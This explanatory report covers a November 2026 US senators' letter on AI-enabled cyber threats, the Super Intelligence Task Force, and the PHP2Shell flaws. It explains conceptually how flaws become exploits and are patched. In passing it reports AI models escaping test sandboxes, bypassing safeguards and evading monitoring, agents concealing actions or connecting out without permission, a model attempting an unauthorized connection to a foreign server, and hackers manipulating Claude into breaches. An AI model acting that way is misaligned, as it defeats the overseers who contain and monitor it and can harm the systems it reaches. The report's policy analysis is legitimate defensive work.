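# The US senators' letter of November 2026 urging the Super Intelligence Task Force to act on AI-enabled cyber threats

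## The letter, its authors and the task force

On 17 November 2026, US senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, wrote to Jay Clayton about cyberattacks that artificial intelligence makes easier. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, and has also chaired President Trump's task force on AI since October. The senators asked the task force to start a national effort to defend American computer systems with AI.

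In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the senators' central claim is that AI is quickly making it easier to find software flaws and use them in attacks, while US defences "are not keeping pace". They cite four recent developments: AI's discovery of decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language on which millions of websites run; AI agents that got into customers' accounts at large US banks; a run of cyberattacks in Japan; and a security test in which a Chinese-developed model tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. This evidence varies widely in strength. Anyone can check a flaw in PHP by reading the code, but a bank that cannot tell whose software is logging in can only report what it observed, and the test concerned a single model. Although the senators' claim is about speed, none of the four developments measures how fast attackers or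 defenders work.

Cirrone (2026), in *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats*, discusses the letter alongside the outages that had just hit technology companies, banks and flights across the country. The senators do not mention the outages.

### Two senators and their committees

Cantwell is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee handles legislation on communications, transport, consumer protection and much of federal science policy. It also oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would set most of the standards under the senators' proposal. A ranking member can question officials and draft bills, but the chair decides what the committee considers.

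Rounds chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department's cyber forces and cyber policy. He also co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators who follow the subject, and has repeatedly pressed the White House to do more about the risks of AI, as Greig and Smalley note in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (2026). The letter gives a large role to NIST, which falls within Cantwell's area, and priority to defence contractors' supply chains, which fall within Rounds's. The other agency the senators rely on, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and answers to a different Senate committee, so a body that spans departments is a natural place to send the request. The senators would need a law to oblige the administration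 to act on it.

This was their second letter to Clayton in five weeks. The first, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced on 13 October, also went to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Much of it concerned the behaviour of AI models themselves. The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped sandboxes (closed environments for testing), bypassed safeguards or evaded monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that the senators asked for more rigorous testing of models, new safety standards and more use of defensive AI. By November they had shifted their focus mostly to defensive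 AI and to ordinary software already in wide use. They also had stronger examples by then, including the flaws that head the November list, which PHP's developers patched on 21 October, eight days after the first letter became public.

### The Super Intelligence Task Force

Trump announced the task force on Sunday 4 October 2026 in a post on Truth Social. The week before, executives of large AI companies had come to the White House and signed a voluntary accord that in effect left them to police themselves. In the post, which ABC News quoted in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), Trump said the task force would coordinate the federal government's effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and would also protect Americans' interests and improve their lives.

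Nothing in that mission statement is about cyberattacks, but the charter comes closer. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, quotes a clause directing the group to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" (SI being super intelligence) while preventing overregulation. At their first official meeting, on 15 October, the members formally adopted the charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure as one of the report's three areas. The subject was therefore on the task force's agenda a month before the senators' November letter. The senators want it to have higher priority, and they urge Clayton to make cyber defence "central to its mission", with a concrete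 plan.

Four officials lead the group: Clayton; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

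Ferguson is best described as a vice chair of the task force, though accounts of who is in charge differ slightly. On the day of the announcement, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton and Ferguson "will head up" the force, which would make Ferguson a co-head. Riley gave exact titles the same day, with Clayton in charge and Ferguson, Kupor and Michael as the three vice chairs. Later reporting fits Riley's version. After the first meeting, Stan (2026) called Clayton the chair and Michael a vice chair in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and the senators' October announcement also names only Clayton as chair.

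The senators want the task force to bring leading AI developers together for a common defence, but Ferguson's work at the FTC complicates his role in that effort. In an earlier article, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Stan (2026) reported that the FTC under Ferguson was investigating two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with METR, a non-profit research group, because AI agents had broken out of the closed systems meant to hold them during tests.

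Riley, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members of the task force. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI czar" until March, are to advise from outside government, although Ruberry counts Sacks as a member. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the companies' accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

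Clayton, whom the Senate had confirmed as intelligence director only in July, came to the task force opposed to slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly. Clayton rejected the idea in a television interview and told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". In their November letter, Cantwell and Rounds ask for defensive AI to reach more organizations sooner, not for slower AI development, so Clayton can grant their request without changing his position.

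Sources use different names for the same task force. Trump calls it the Super Intelligence Force. The senators wrote "White House Task Force for Super Intelligence" in October and "Super Intelligence Task Force" in November, and many journalists write "the White House's AI task force". The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of 29 September, in which Trump told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. The order uses it for AI in general, whereas researchers normally reserve it for hypothetical systems far more capable than any human. The order does not cover senators, and Cantwell and Rounds write "AI" throughout, except in the task force's name.

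### How a flaw becomes an attack, and how it closes

The senators' argument depends on a sequence of events that security specialists take for granted, starting with a mistake in a program. Most mistakes do little harm, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker make the software do something its owner did not allow. For example, a programmer might set aside memory for 200 characters to hold a name entered in a web form, but forget to check how many arrive. If a visitor sends 5,000, the extra characters overwrite whatever lies next to that space, and if the visitor picks them well, the computer may run some of them as commands.

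Somebody has to discover the mistake, whether the developer, an independent researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service. They all use much the same methods: they read the code, or feed the program malformed input until it crashes. AI models can do both across far more code than people have time for, including old code that nobody has looked at for years. A model that can find the missing length check for a defender can also find it for an attacker.

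An **exploit** is a working method, usually a small program, for using a vulnerability to get a result the attacker wants. Knowing that a program crashes is not enough to break into it. The most serious result is remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on someone else's computer over a network. Writing an exploit takes skill and many failed attempts, so AI can save an attacker a lot of labour. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a reported flaw is real and to decide which flaws to fix first.

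Honest people who find a vulnerability normally report it privately to the software's maintainers, while criminals tell nobody. Under coordinated disclosure, everyone involved keeps the vulnerability secret until a fix is ready, then publishes both together. This works best when few other people are likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Capable AI makes it more likely that others will, since several parties may be using similar models to search the same code. AI can also help defenders sort incoming reports and weed out false ones.

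The maintainers patch the software to remove the vulnerability. For the web form, the patch might be a single line that checks the length of the input. AI can draft the patch and test whether it breaks anything else. But publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the vulnerability. AI speeds up that comparison, and everyone who has not yet installed the patch is a possible target.

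A patch protects a computer only once it is installed. A hospital or bank has to check that its other systems still work with the changed software, and often has to take a system offline to install the patch. The senators write that testing and installing patches across connected systems "can take weeks or months". In the meantime, an organization can use a temporary block, such as a firewall rule that rejects the malicious input. AI can help list the machines at risk, write such rules and test the patch on a copy of the system. Attackers can also use AI to search the internet for machines that still run the old version.

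Rushing to install fixes can also cause disruption. Greig and Smalley report that on the day of the letter Clayton tied the recent outages to patching. He told Fox Business that many institutions were taking systems down to fix newly identified flaws, and "they're not coming back as expected in all cases". He described this as "just an upgrade in patching". Clayton sounded calmer than the senators, who see a country falling behind, but they agree that finding flaws has become quick while installing the fixes remains slow and disruptive.

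Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to install a patch, and attackers need 20 days to build an exploit once the patch is public. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the exposure grows to 28 days, even though the hospital works as fast as before. If the hospital then halves its own time to 15 days, it is still exposed for 13 days, longer than at the start. (If attackers find the flaw first, the exposure begins before any patch exists.) The senators would therefore be right if AI takes more days off writing exploits than off installing patches, even if attackers are no better at using AI than defenders. The senators cite no measurements of whether this has happened. If patches are installed everywhere, though, faster discovery could make software safer in the long run, because each old flaw that defenders find and fix is gone for good.

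AI agents now do much of this work. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an agent takes actions by itself, such as running code or using a website. Agents are well suited to finding flaws because the search is mostly a repeated cycle of running the program, reading the error and changing something. But an agent that repairs software needs access to the systems it repairs, and the senators warn that such agents can introduce dangerous code or exceed their instructions. They therefore treat the security of defensive agents as a separate priority.

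NIST and CISA would carry out much of the plan. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance, which private companies mostly follow by choice. Its AI centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to match the President's terminology. CISA helps protect the networks of civilian federal agencies and the country's critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. Private companies own much of that infrastructure and install their own patches, so the senators want infrastructure operators, AI developers and cybersecurity companies to work with the agencies.

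## What the senators asked for

Cantwell and Rounds rest their request on four premises, which appear in the middle of the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published:

1. AI can find weaknesses in software, and help attackers exploit them, faster than many organizations can respond.
2. Even when a patch exists, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months, and the work may disrupt essential services.
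3. AI agents that write code, reach sensitive systems and act independently create new security risks.
4. Individual companies cannot solve a problem that spans the whole digital economy.

The senators conclude that the United States needs a coordinated national plan. They write that the country already has the expertise but lacks a strategy for combining it, agreeing on common security standards and putting good defences into wide use.

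The senators give no source for how long patching takes. Nor do they explain why companies could not organize a common defence themselves, as some already do. The senators want the task force to build on one such effort, the Open Secure AI Alliance of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. They make a better case for federal help later, when they insist that defensive tools reach banks, hospitals, utilities, small businesses and government agencies as well as the largest technology companies. A small hospital gains little from an alliance of software firms if it has nobody to test and install the patches.

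The four recent developments they cite are evidence of different kinds:

- The PHP flaws are documented mistakes in software, and governments and companies shut down websites to patch them.
- The reports of AI agents in customers' accounts are observations by the banks themselves.
- The Japanese cases are reports of real intrusions, which led to large data breaches and leaks at companies and financial institutions.
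- The attempt to reach a Chinese server is a single test result, which researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported for one of the Qwen models.

The PHP flaws are the senators' most useful example because they bear on both how well AI finds flaws and how disruptive the repairs can be. The senators also cite CNN's estimate that the problem could affect up to 70% of the world's websites, which measures possible exposure, not actual attacks. The bank reports and the Qwen test support the warning about agents and models but have little to do with whether attackers are outpacing defenders. The senators describe large-scale harm only in the Japanese case, where they refer to threats "bolstered by the power of AI" without explaining what AI did in any particular attack.

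### The two priorities

The senators want the task force to convene leading AI developers (including open-source developers), cybersecurity companies, operators of critical infrastructure, NIST, CISA, other federal agencies and the National Laboratories, which do research for the Department of Energy. They may not mean to include the people who maintain ordinary software such as PHP, since they mention open-source developers only as a kind of AI developer. Those maintainers would have to check and release many of the patches.

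The group's first priority would be to "use the full suite of cyber tools to secure our existing digital infrastructure". Some of these tools would use AI to search for vulnerabilities continuously, write and test fixes, and stop attacks before they spread. The senators add that, besides finding vulnerabilities, organizations need ways to protect exposed systems immediately and fix them permanently. NIST would work with other agencies, industry, academics and independent experts on guidance, evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools, and CISA would speed up the adoption of these tools across critical infrastructure. Federal websites, the widely used software that underpins the internet, and the supply chains that support national security would get priority.

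The second request is to "secure the AI agents we use to discover vulnerabilities in systems". The senators worry about agents that add vulnerabilities, conceal what they have done or connect to outside systems without permission. NIST would lead work on standards for these agents, covering secure test environments, limits on what the agents may access and do, and continuous monitoring. The standards would also cover the models and other software the agents depend on, including foreign models. The senators also want agents whose behaviour people can explain and independently test, and audits of whether organizations maintain effective controls. They write only that the standards "should strive" for this, which leaves NIST some room where good methods do not yet exist.

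They insist that both priorities advance together. Powerful tools will accomplish little if organizations cannot use them quickly and safely, and agents without proper controls may open new security holes while closing old ones. For example, an agent that can patch 500 hospital computers in an afternoon can install a faulty patch just as fast, opening a hole in each machine. A technician working by hand would have more chance to notice the problem after the first few.

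The priorities also conflict, which the senators do not discuss. Testing a patch in a closed environment and waiting for a person to approve an agent's changes both take time, which the senators want to save. NIST would have to decide how much delay to accept for a given amount of safety. The senators ask for "risk-based guidance", so the acceptable delay could presumably differ between a power station and a small shop's website.

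### The grand challenge and the plan

To put the priorities into practice, the senators propose a "national cyber defense grand challenge", a publicly run programme with a measurable technical goal. It would build on proposals such as Operation Patchlight, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Government, industry, the National Laboratories and researchers would use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities in critical parts of the web and in software that many people rely on. They would have to show, on real federal systems, critical infrastructure and defence supply chains, that AI can cut the time from the discovery of a critical vulnerability to "effective protection". NIST would devise independent ways to measure the results, including the speed and reliability of the fixes, and other agencies would help to spread whatever worked.

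Time to effective protection is a more useful measure than the number of flaws found, which would favor tools that overwhelm maintainers with reports. But the senators do not define time to effective protection. Suppose researchers discover a critical flaw on 1 March, and a bank blocks the malicious input with a firewall rule on 2 March and finishes installing the patch on 9 April. The time to effective protection is 1 day if the firewall rule counts and 39 days if only the patch does. The senators would probably count the rule, provided it worked, because they ask for immediate protection as well as permanent fixes.

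NIST would also have to decide when to start counting, because if a criminal finds a flaw first, nobody else may know when that happened. An average could mislead too, because a programme might halve the typical organization's time while thousands of small businesses never installed the patch.

The senators ask the task force for a concrete plan that does four things:

- identifies a national grand challenge
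- assigns responsibilities to agencies
- establishes measurable milestones
- specifies the resources and authorities needed to carry it out

The senators outline the grand challenge and suggest roles for NIST and CISA, but leave the rest to the task force. They propose no budget and no target for reducing the time to protection. Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the senators called on the White House to "take immediate action". That phrase does not appear in the letter, and the senators set no deadline for the plan. They also do not ask for a rule requiring any company to use defensive AI or to patch within a fixed time. If the task force decided it needed the power to impose such requirements, it could list that power among the "authorities", and Congress would probably have to grant it.

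### Two errors to avoid in reading the coverage

Some journalists introduced the letter by mentioning the November outages. Cirrone presented it as "following nationwide tech, bank and flight outages", and Miller (2026), in *Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate*, set it amid a wave of cyberattacks and "digital disruptions". The letter did follow the outages, but the senators did not cite them as grounds for their requests, as a reader of this coverage could easily conclude. The senators come closest when they remark that installing patches may disrupt essential services. That remark fits Clayton's account of the outages as a side effect of patching, and does not support the idea that AI-enabled attacks caused them.

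Greig and Smalley's other error concerns China. They report the lawmakers as saying that people were widely using Chinese-developed models "for a variety of nefarious purposes". The senators describe only one attempted connection by one model, and add that the finding "does not establish deliberate malicious behavior". They use it to illustrate what a model might do without its users' knowledge. Greig and Smalley also report a recent FBI warning about a Chinese tool that automates much of the work of breaking into a network. That warning would be much better evidence of malicious use, but the senators do not cite it.

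### Earlier letters from Congress

Members of Congress had been writing to the administration about AI and cyberattacks for almost a year. In December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, and Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had just revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had manipulated its Claude model into breaching companies and government agencies. Hassan and Ernst mainly wanted information, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They asked what Cairncross's office had discussed with Anthropic, whether the hackers had attacked American targets, whether the White House knew of similar incidents, and how the office planned to work with AI companies to limit such misuse.

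By May 2026 lawmakers were worried less about any one attack than about the number of flaws that AI could find. On 13 May a bipartisan group led by Representative Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, wrote to Cairncross about Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. Their letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) repeats Anthropic's report that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had discovered were still unpatched when it announced the model on 7 April. That figure dates from soon after a burst of discoveries, so it doesn't measure how slowly developers patch. Most of the flaws were also still secret, so outsiders could not check them as they can now check the PHP flaws.

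Axios' *Scoop* counted 32 signatories, although the posted letter has 35 names. The House members made seven requests, in far more detail than Cantwell and Rounds later gave. They wanted a plan for handling a flood of vulnerability reports, including how to verify them, remove duplicates and decide which to fix first. They also wanted the government to identify the most critical software, help infrastructure operators install patches, decide which findings were too dangerous to publish, give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, and watch for sudden jumps in what models can do. Last, they asked which legal obstacles Congress should remove, and whether the government had enough authority if an attack was imminent and "involuntary patching" became necessary. They requested a briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

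The House members also cited Operation Patchlight, six months before the senators did. They wanted CISA to coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities, with NIST in support, whereas Cantwell and Rounds give NIST most of the technical work and ask CISA to distribute the tools. The senators have no equivalent of the House plan for sorting vulnerability reports. This is a gap, because a grand challenge that used AI to search widely used software would produce many more reports.

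In August, members of the U.S. Senate argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that the government needed a legal framework for evaluating the most advanced models. They gave the administration 30 days to clarify its current policy.

### What changed between October and November

Model testing was also a large part of Cantwell and Rounds's letter to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October. They called for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, and opened with the "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that the companies and outside researchers were investigating incidents on that scale. The figure counts cases under investigation, not confirmed escapes. Johnson more cautiously describes hundreds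 of incidents, possibly tens of thousands. The senators did not mention these incidents in their November letter.

The senators also dropped their request for independent testing of advanced models. In October they had wanted NIST's AI centre, the Department of Energy and the National Laboratories to test models for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical dangers, and the ability to escape closed environments. Universities and qualified outside evaluators would have tested models too. This would have mattered because, as Johnson explains, AI companies and auditors they choose currently do almost all of this testing. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that METR had accepted OpenAI's invitation to investigate a hacking incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's researchers are allowed to publish some findings, such as those on potentially catastrophic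 risks, but non-disclosure agreements restrict what else they can discuss.

The senators kept other October requests in a narrower form. The standards they requested in October would have covered the places where companies develop, train, test and use advanced AI, and would have guarded against agents that escape or exceed their permissions. In November they asked for similar protections, but for defensive agents and the environments in which those agents operate. They still wanted the National Laboratories to have a role, now in helping to find and fix flaws in ordinary software. In October they had also asked for more money and expertise for NIST's AI centre, but in November they mentioned only the "resources" that the task force's plan should specify.

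Defensive AI had been one of four themes in October. The senators built on it in November by adding the four recent developments, the grand challenge with its measure of success, and the four-part plan. They may consider their October requests still in effect, but in the November letter they no longer ask anyone to test a powerful new model before attackers can get it.

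## The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP flaws have by far the fullest public record of the four developments the senators cite. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two critical vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, soon known jointly as PHP2Shell. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Under certain conditions, either flaw let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password.

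A human developer noticed signs of one of these flaws in 2024, although the senators credit AI with discovering them. PHP's security team then failed to agree on a fix. In August 2026, researchers working with AI proved that attackers could exploit the flaw, which made the fix urgent.

### What went wrong inside PHP

A server that runs PHP keeps several worker processes running. When a visitor asks for a page, one worker runs the site's code, sends back the result, cleans up and takes the next request, usually from a different visitor. PHP limits how much memory a single request may use, so that one badly written page can't use up the server's memory. If a request goes over the limit, PHP stops it with a fatal error.

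Both flaws occur when a request stops at a bad moment. The main source on them is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. In the first flaw, a request runs out of memory while PHP is building an internal record. PHP leaves the record half finished and later treats it as complete. For example, suppose the record should hold the size of a piece of data and its location in memory, but PHP has written only the size when the request stops. The location field then contains whatever was there before, and code that uses it will read or overwrite the wrong part of memory.

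The second flaw involves two requests handled by the same worker. The first request ends in a fatal error, but PHP keeps a pointer to memory that belonged to that request. During the next request, PHP follows the old pointer, although the memory may now hold something else. With either flaw, an attacker who can influence the contents of the memory PHP wrongly uses may be able to turn a crash into remote code execution.

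A website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. On one common type of server with default settings, an attacker could trigger the first flaw before any of the site's code ran, though on another the attack had to go through the application. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), an account by researchers at the security company Wiz, also shows that an attacker could read a worker's memory, which may contain passwords and keys belonging to other visitors or to the server. It lists four exploitable bugs under the two CVE numbers and mentions further variants.

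Nearly every request relies on the code in question, because every request uses memory and any request can fail. That made the flaws both serious and hard to fix. The security team drew up several competing repairs. Some would have broken existing websites. Others risked giving attackers a new way to knock a site offline, or would have forced changes to many extensions, the add-on modules that other people write for PHP.

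PHP could, for instance, discard the whole worker after every memory error, so that nothing half finished survived. But then anyone able to cause the error could keep a site busy starting new workers. Changing how PHP's memory functions behave might avoid that problem, but extensions call the same functions and were written for the old behaviour.

### From a suspicion to a working attack

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years, and the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, paid for it. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a developer contracted by the foundation found the first signs of the out-of-memory flaw. The team could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out, and gave priority to other problems with clear effects.

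By the foundation's account, work on a fix stalled and restarted repeatedly over months, so Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, is too harsh in writing that officials took no action in 2024. The security team decided by consensus and could not choose between the competing fixes, and its members feared the consequences of releasing the wrong one. Few developers knew the engine well enough to help, and those few had other duties. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since begun to move to majority decisions.

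*php2shell* (2026), an account by Calif, the security firm that carried out the 2026 audit and proved the attack, gives a simpler explanation: the bug remained after 2024 because nobody had proved that it was exploitable. The two explanations are compatible, since without a known attack the team could keep putting off a choice that all its members disliked.

PHP came under much closer examination in 2026. Early in the year the foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that worried House members in May. In June OpenAI launched Patch the Planet. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) describes it as part of the company's wider cybersecurity programme. The foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, and Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July.

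Calif's researchers did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. But by 1 August they had found the first weak point they could use to attack WordPress, the popular website software. They then found two more, which gave them reliable attacks on both common server types. On 11 August they reported a remote code execution flaw to PHP, with the same root cause as the problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. Wiz reported further methods of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

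The foundation made the repair its security staff's top priority from 11 August, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. They had patches ready 71 days after the report.

### Whether AI discovered the flaws

A person had already found the problem underlying the first flaw, and the security team suspected that it was dangerous. The AI-assisted researchers proved that it was, which mattered more in practice than another report of the same bug would have, but "discovered" is the wrong word for their contribution. The word suits the second flaw better, because the foundation mentions no earlier sign of it and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Wiz with discovering and reporting both flaws independently. But the two flaws are closely related, and a researcher who understood one would have had a good idea where to look for the other.

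People also guided the AI. Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, but they attribute their early success to "asking the right questions" about work by Stefan Esser, a security researcher who in 2004 found the first remotely exploitable vulnerability in PHP's memory limit. Esser thought it serious enough to keep his exploit private, and two companies later wrote their own. Human experts had therefore exploited a closely related flaw 22 years earlier without AI. Another clue came in 2020, when a user reported that certain long inputs made PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, but little came of the report.

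Tzadik and colleagues write that the exploit needed so many linked steps that it was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". With advanced models, they could develop working exploits and adapt them to several applications in hours. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that Sol played a key role in identifying the problem. Wiz sells security and OpenAI sells the model, so both gain from a dramatic story.

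The foundation's dates are better evidence, since its account embarrasses the foundation. Its developers found no attack in two years, while Calif found one within twelve days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* makes much the same comparison in its headline, which says AI-assisted researchers needed two weeks for a bug that had "stumped human developers". But AI was not the only difference between the two efforts. In 2024 a few overworked maintainers were thinking about an attack between other jobs, and the repair had stumped them at least as much as the attack. The specialists in 2026 worked on PHP as their main task and knew Esser's research. Some of the gain surely came from attention and expertise, and nobody can tell from this case how long Calif would have needed without the model.

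Even with that doubt, the proof is more worrying than the discovery alone would have been. Large software projects have lists of bugs that look dangerous in theory but that nobody has managed to exploit, and maintainers sensibly leave them for later. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026), Michael Leland of the security company Island said that defenders had always relied on the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" to give them time, and that the gap was closing fast. If he is right, the senators' argument applies to known bugs as well as newly found ones, and some of the oldest entries on those lists need another look.

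The PHP case alone doesn't show how often this will happen. Calif chose PHP as a high-impact target, and the teams that succeeded had strong models and a lot of expertise. The earlier scan with Mythos can't have given the security team a route to remote code execution, because the reports of 11 August changed the team's priorities. One success after several audits that found no such route could mean that these finds are rare, or that researchers are only now learning how to ask models for them.

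### How old the flaws are

The senators call the flaws decades old. Published figures range from ten years to 22, largely because people are dating different things:

- **About ten years.** Tzadik and colleagues write that at least one of the flaws affects every version of PHP from the last decade.
- **14 years.** They also trace the affected versions back to PHP 5.4, which came out in March 2012.
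- **22 years.** On the day of the leak, a rumour had it that every version since PHP 5 was vulnerable. PHP 5 came out in July 2004, the same month in which Esser published his related vulnerability.

Fourteen years is the figure with the firmest basis, since it comes from researchers who tested the flaws and named a version. It applies to at least one of them, not necessarily to both. Tzadik and colleagues do write in their summary that the underlying flaws "had been present for decades", but further down they blame design decisions, some of them "made over a decade ago". "Decades-old" is therefore a fair description of the weakness in PHP's design and a generous one for the vulnerabilities that the October patches fixed. (In May Calif had written up a different PHP flaw that really was 21 years old, which may have added to the confusion.)

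The senators' point still holds after the correction. A flaw that remained for 14 years in some of the most widely used code in the world shows how much human reviewers can miss, or notice and not fix.

### The leak and the early patches

The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks. The developers had planned to publish them together with the patches on Thursday 22 October. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz helped to check the patch, software distributors received it in advance, and companies such as Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Amazon prepared temporary blocks for customers who couldn't install it immediately.

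The news leaked on Tuesday 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on Hacker News, a technology forum. Citing a "reliable source", the user wrote that two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 would be announced on Thursday. (Tzadik and colleagues put the highest score at 9.2.) Later that day watchTowr, a security company that knew of the embargo, confirmed that the flaws were real. The user has since claimed not to have known of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

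The developers brought the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because they were still packaging the patches. Meanwhile, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and Greig reports that they helped other people start writing exploits. The foundation followed several of these attempts through Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

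Early on Wednesday Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-packaged software, released packages that already contained the patch. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported the foundation's complaint. Attackers could now study the patch, while people who didn't use Chainguard still had to wait for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploits justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, a commentary on a PHP news site, argues that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard was wrong to release the patch early.

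Lorenc's premise has more support than Barnes allows. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, found that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. But those attempts don't show that anyone had a working attack, and if attackers were already at work, every unprotected site needed the patch, not only those of one distributor's customers. Releasing it early to some customers made the last hours before the public release more dangerous for everyone else.

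The official patches for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 followed at 14:00 UTC on Wednesday. The secret got out through a forum post, a video published in error and a company's decision to act early, and AI had no evident part in any of these. In coordinated disclosure, the risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations that prepare protections in advance. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage procedure for flaws found by AI, based on the PHP experience. Under it, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

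Amazon recorded an apparent attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whoever made the attempt may have found the flaws independently, heard about them from one of the many people who knew, or been testing defences. A single attempt of unknown origin isn't enough to tell which. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's record is consistent with that claim, since the researchers found the flaws more than two months before the attempt, but attackers may have known about them before anyone could install a patch.

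### How long protection took

PHP2Shell is a good test of the senators' proposed measure, time to effective protection, because the result depends heavily on when the measurement starts and ends.

The patches came on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report on 11 August and 81 days after its first finding on 1 August. The developer had noticed the first signs in 2024, about two years before the patches, and a faster decision would have helped most in that time. A programme that measured response time only from a proven exploit would leave out that whole period.

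The end of the period is just as uncertain, because operators still had to install the patch. InfoQ describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell that it had arrived. Temporary blocks gave customers of Cloudflare and similar companies some protection. Others shared changes to PHP's settings as a stopgap, but *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of early reactions, quotes Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, warning that only patching or upgrading would be enough.

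PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2, and Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may not receive a patch. An analysis by VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, reported a version that no longer gets updates. Only 85,000 reported the newest release available before the emergency. The rest were running an outdated release of a supported version or did not reveal their version, so the true share of abandoned versions could be well above 15%.

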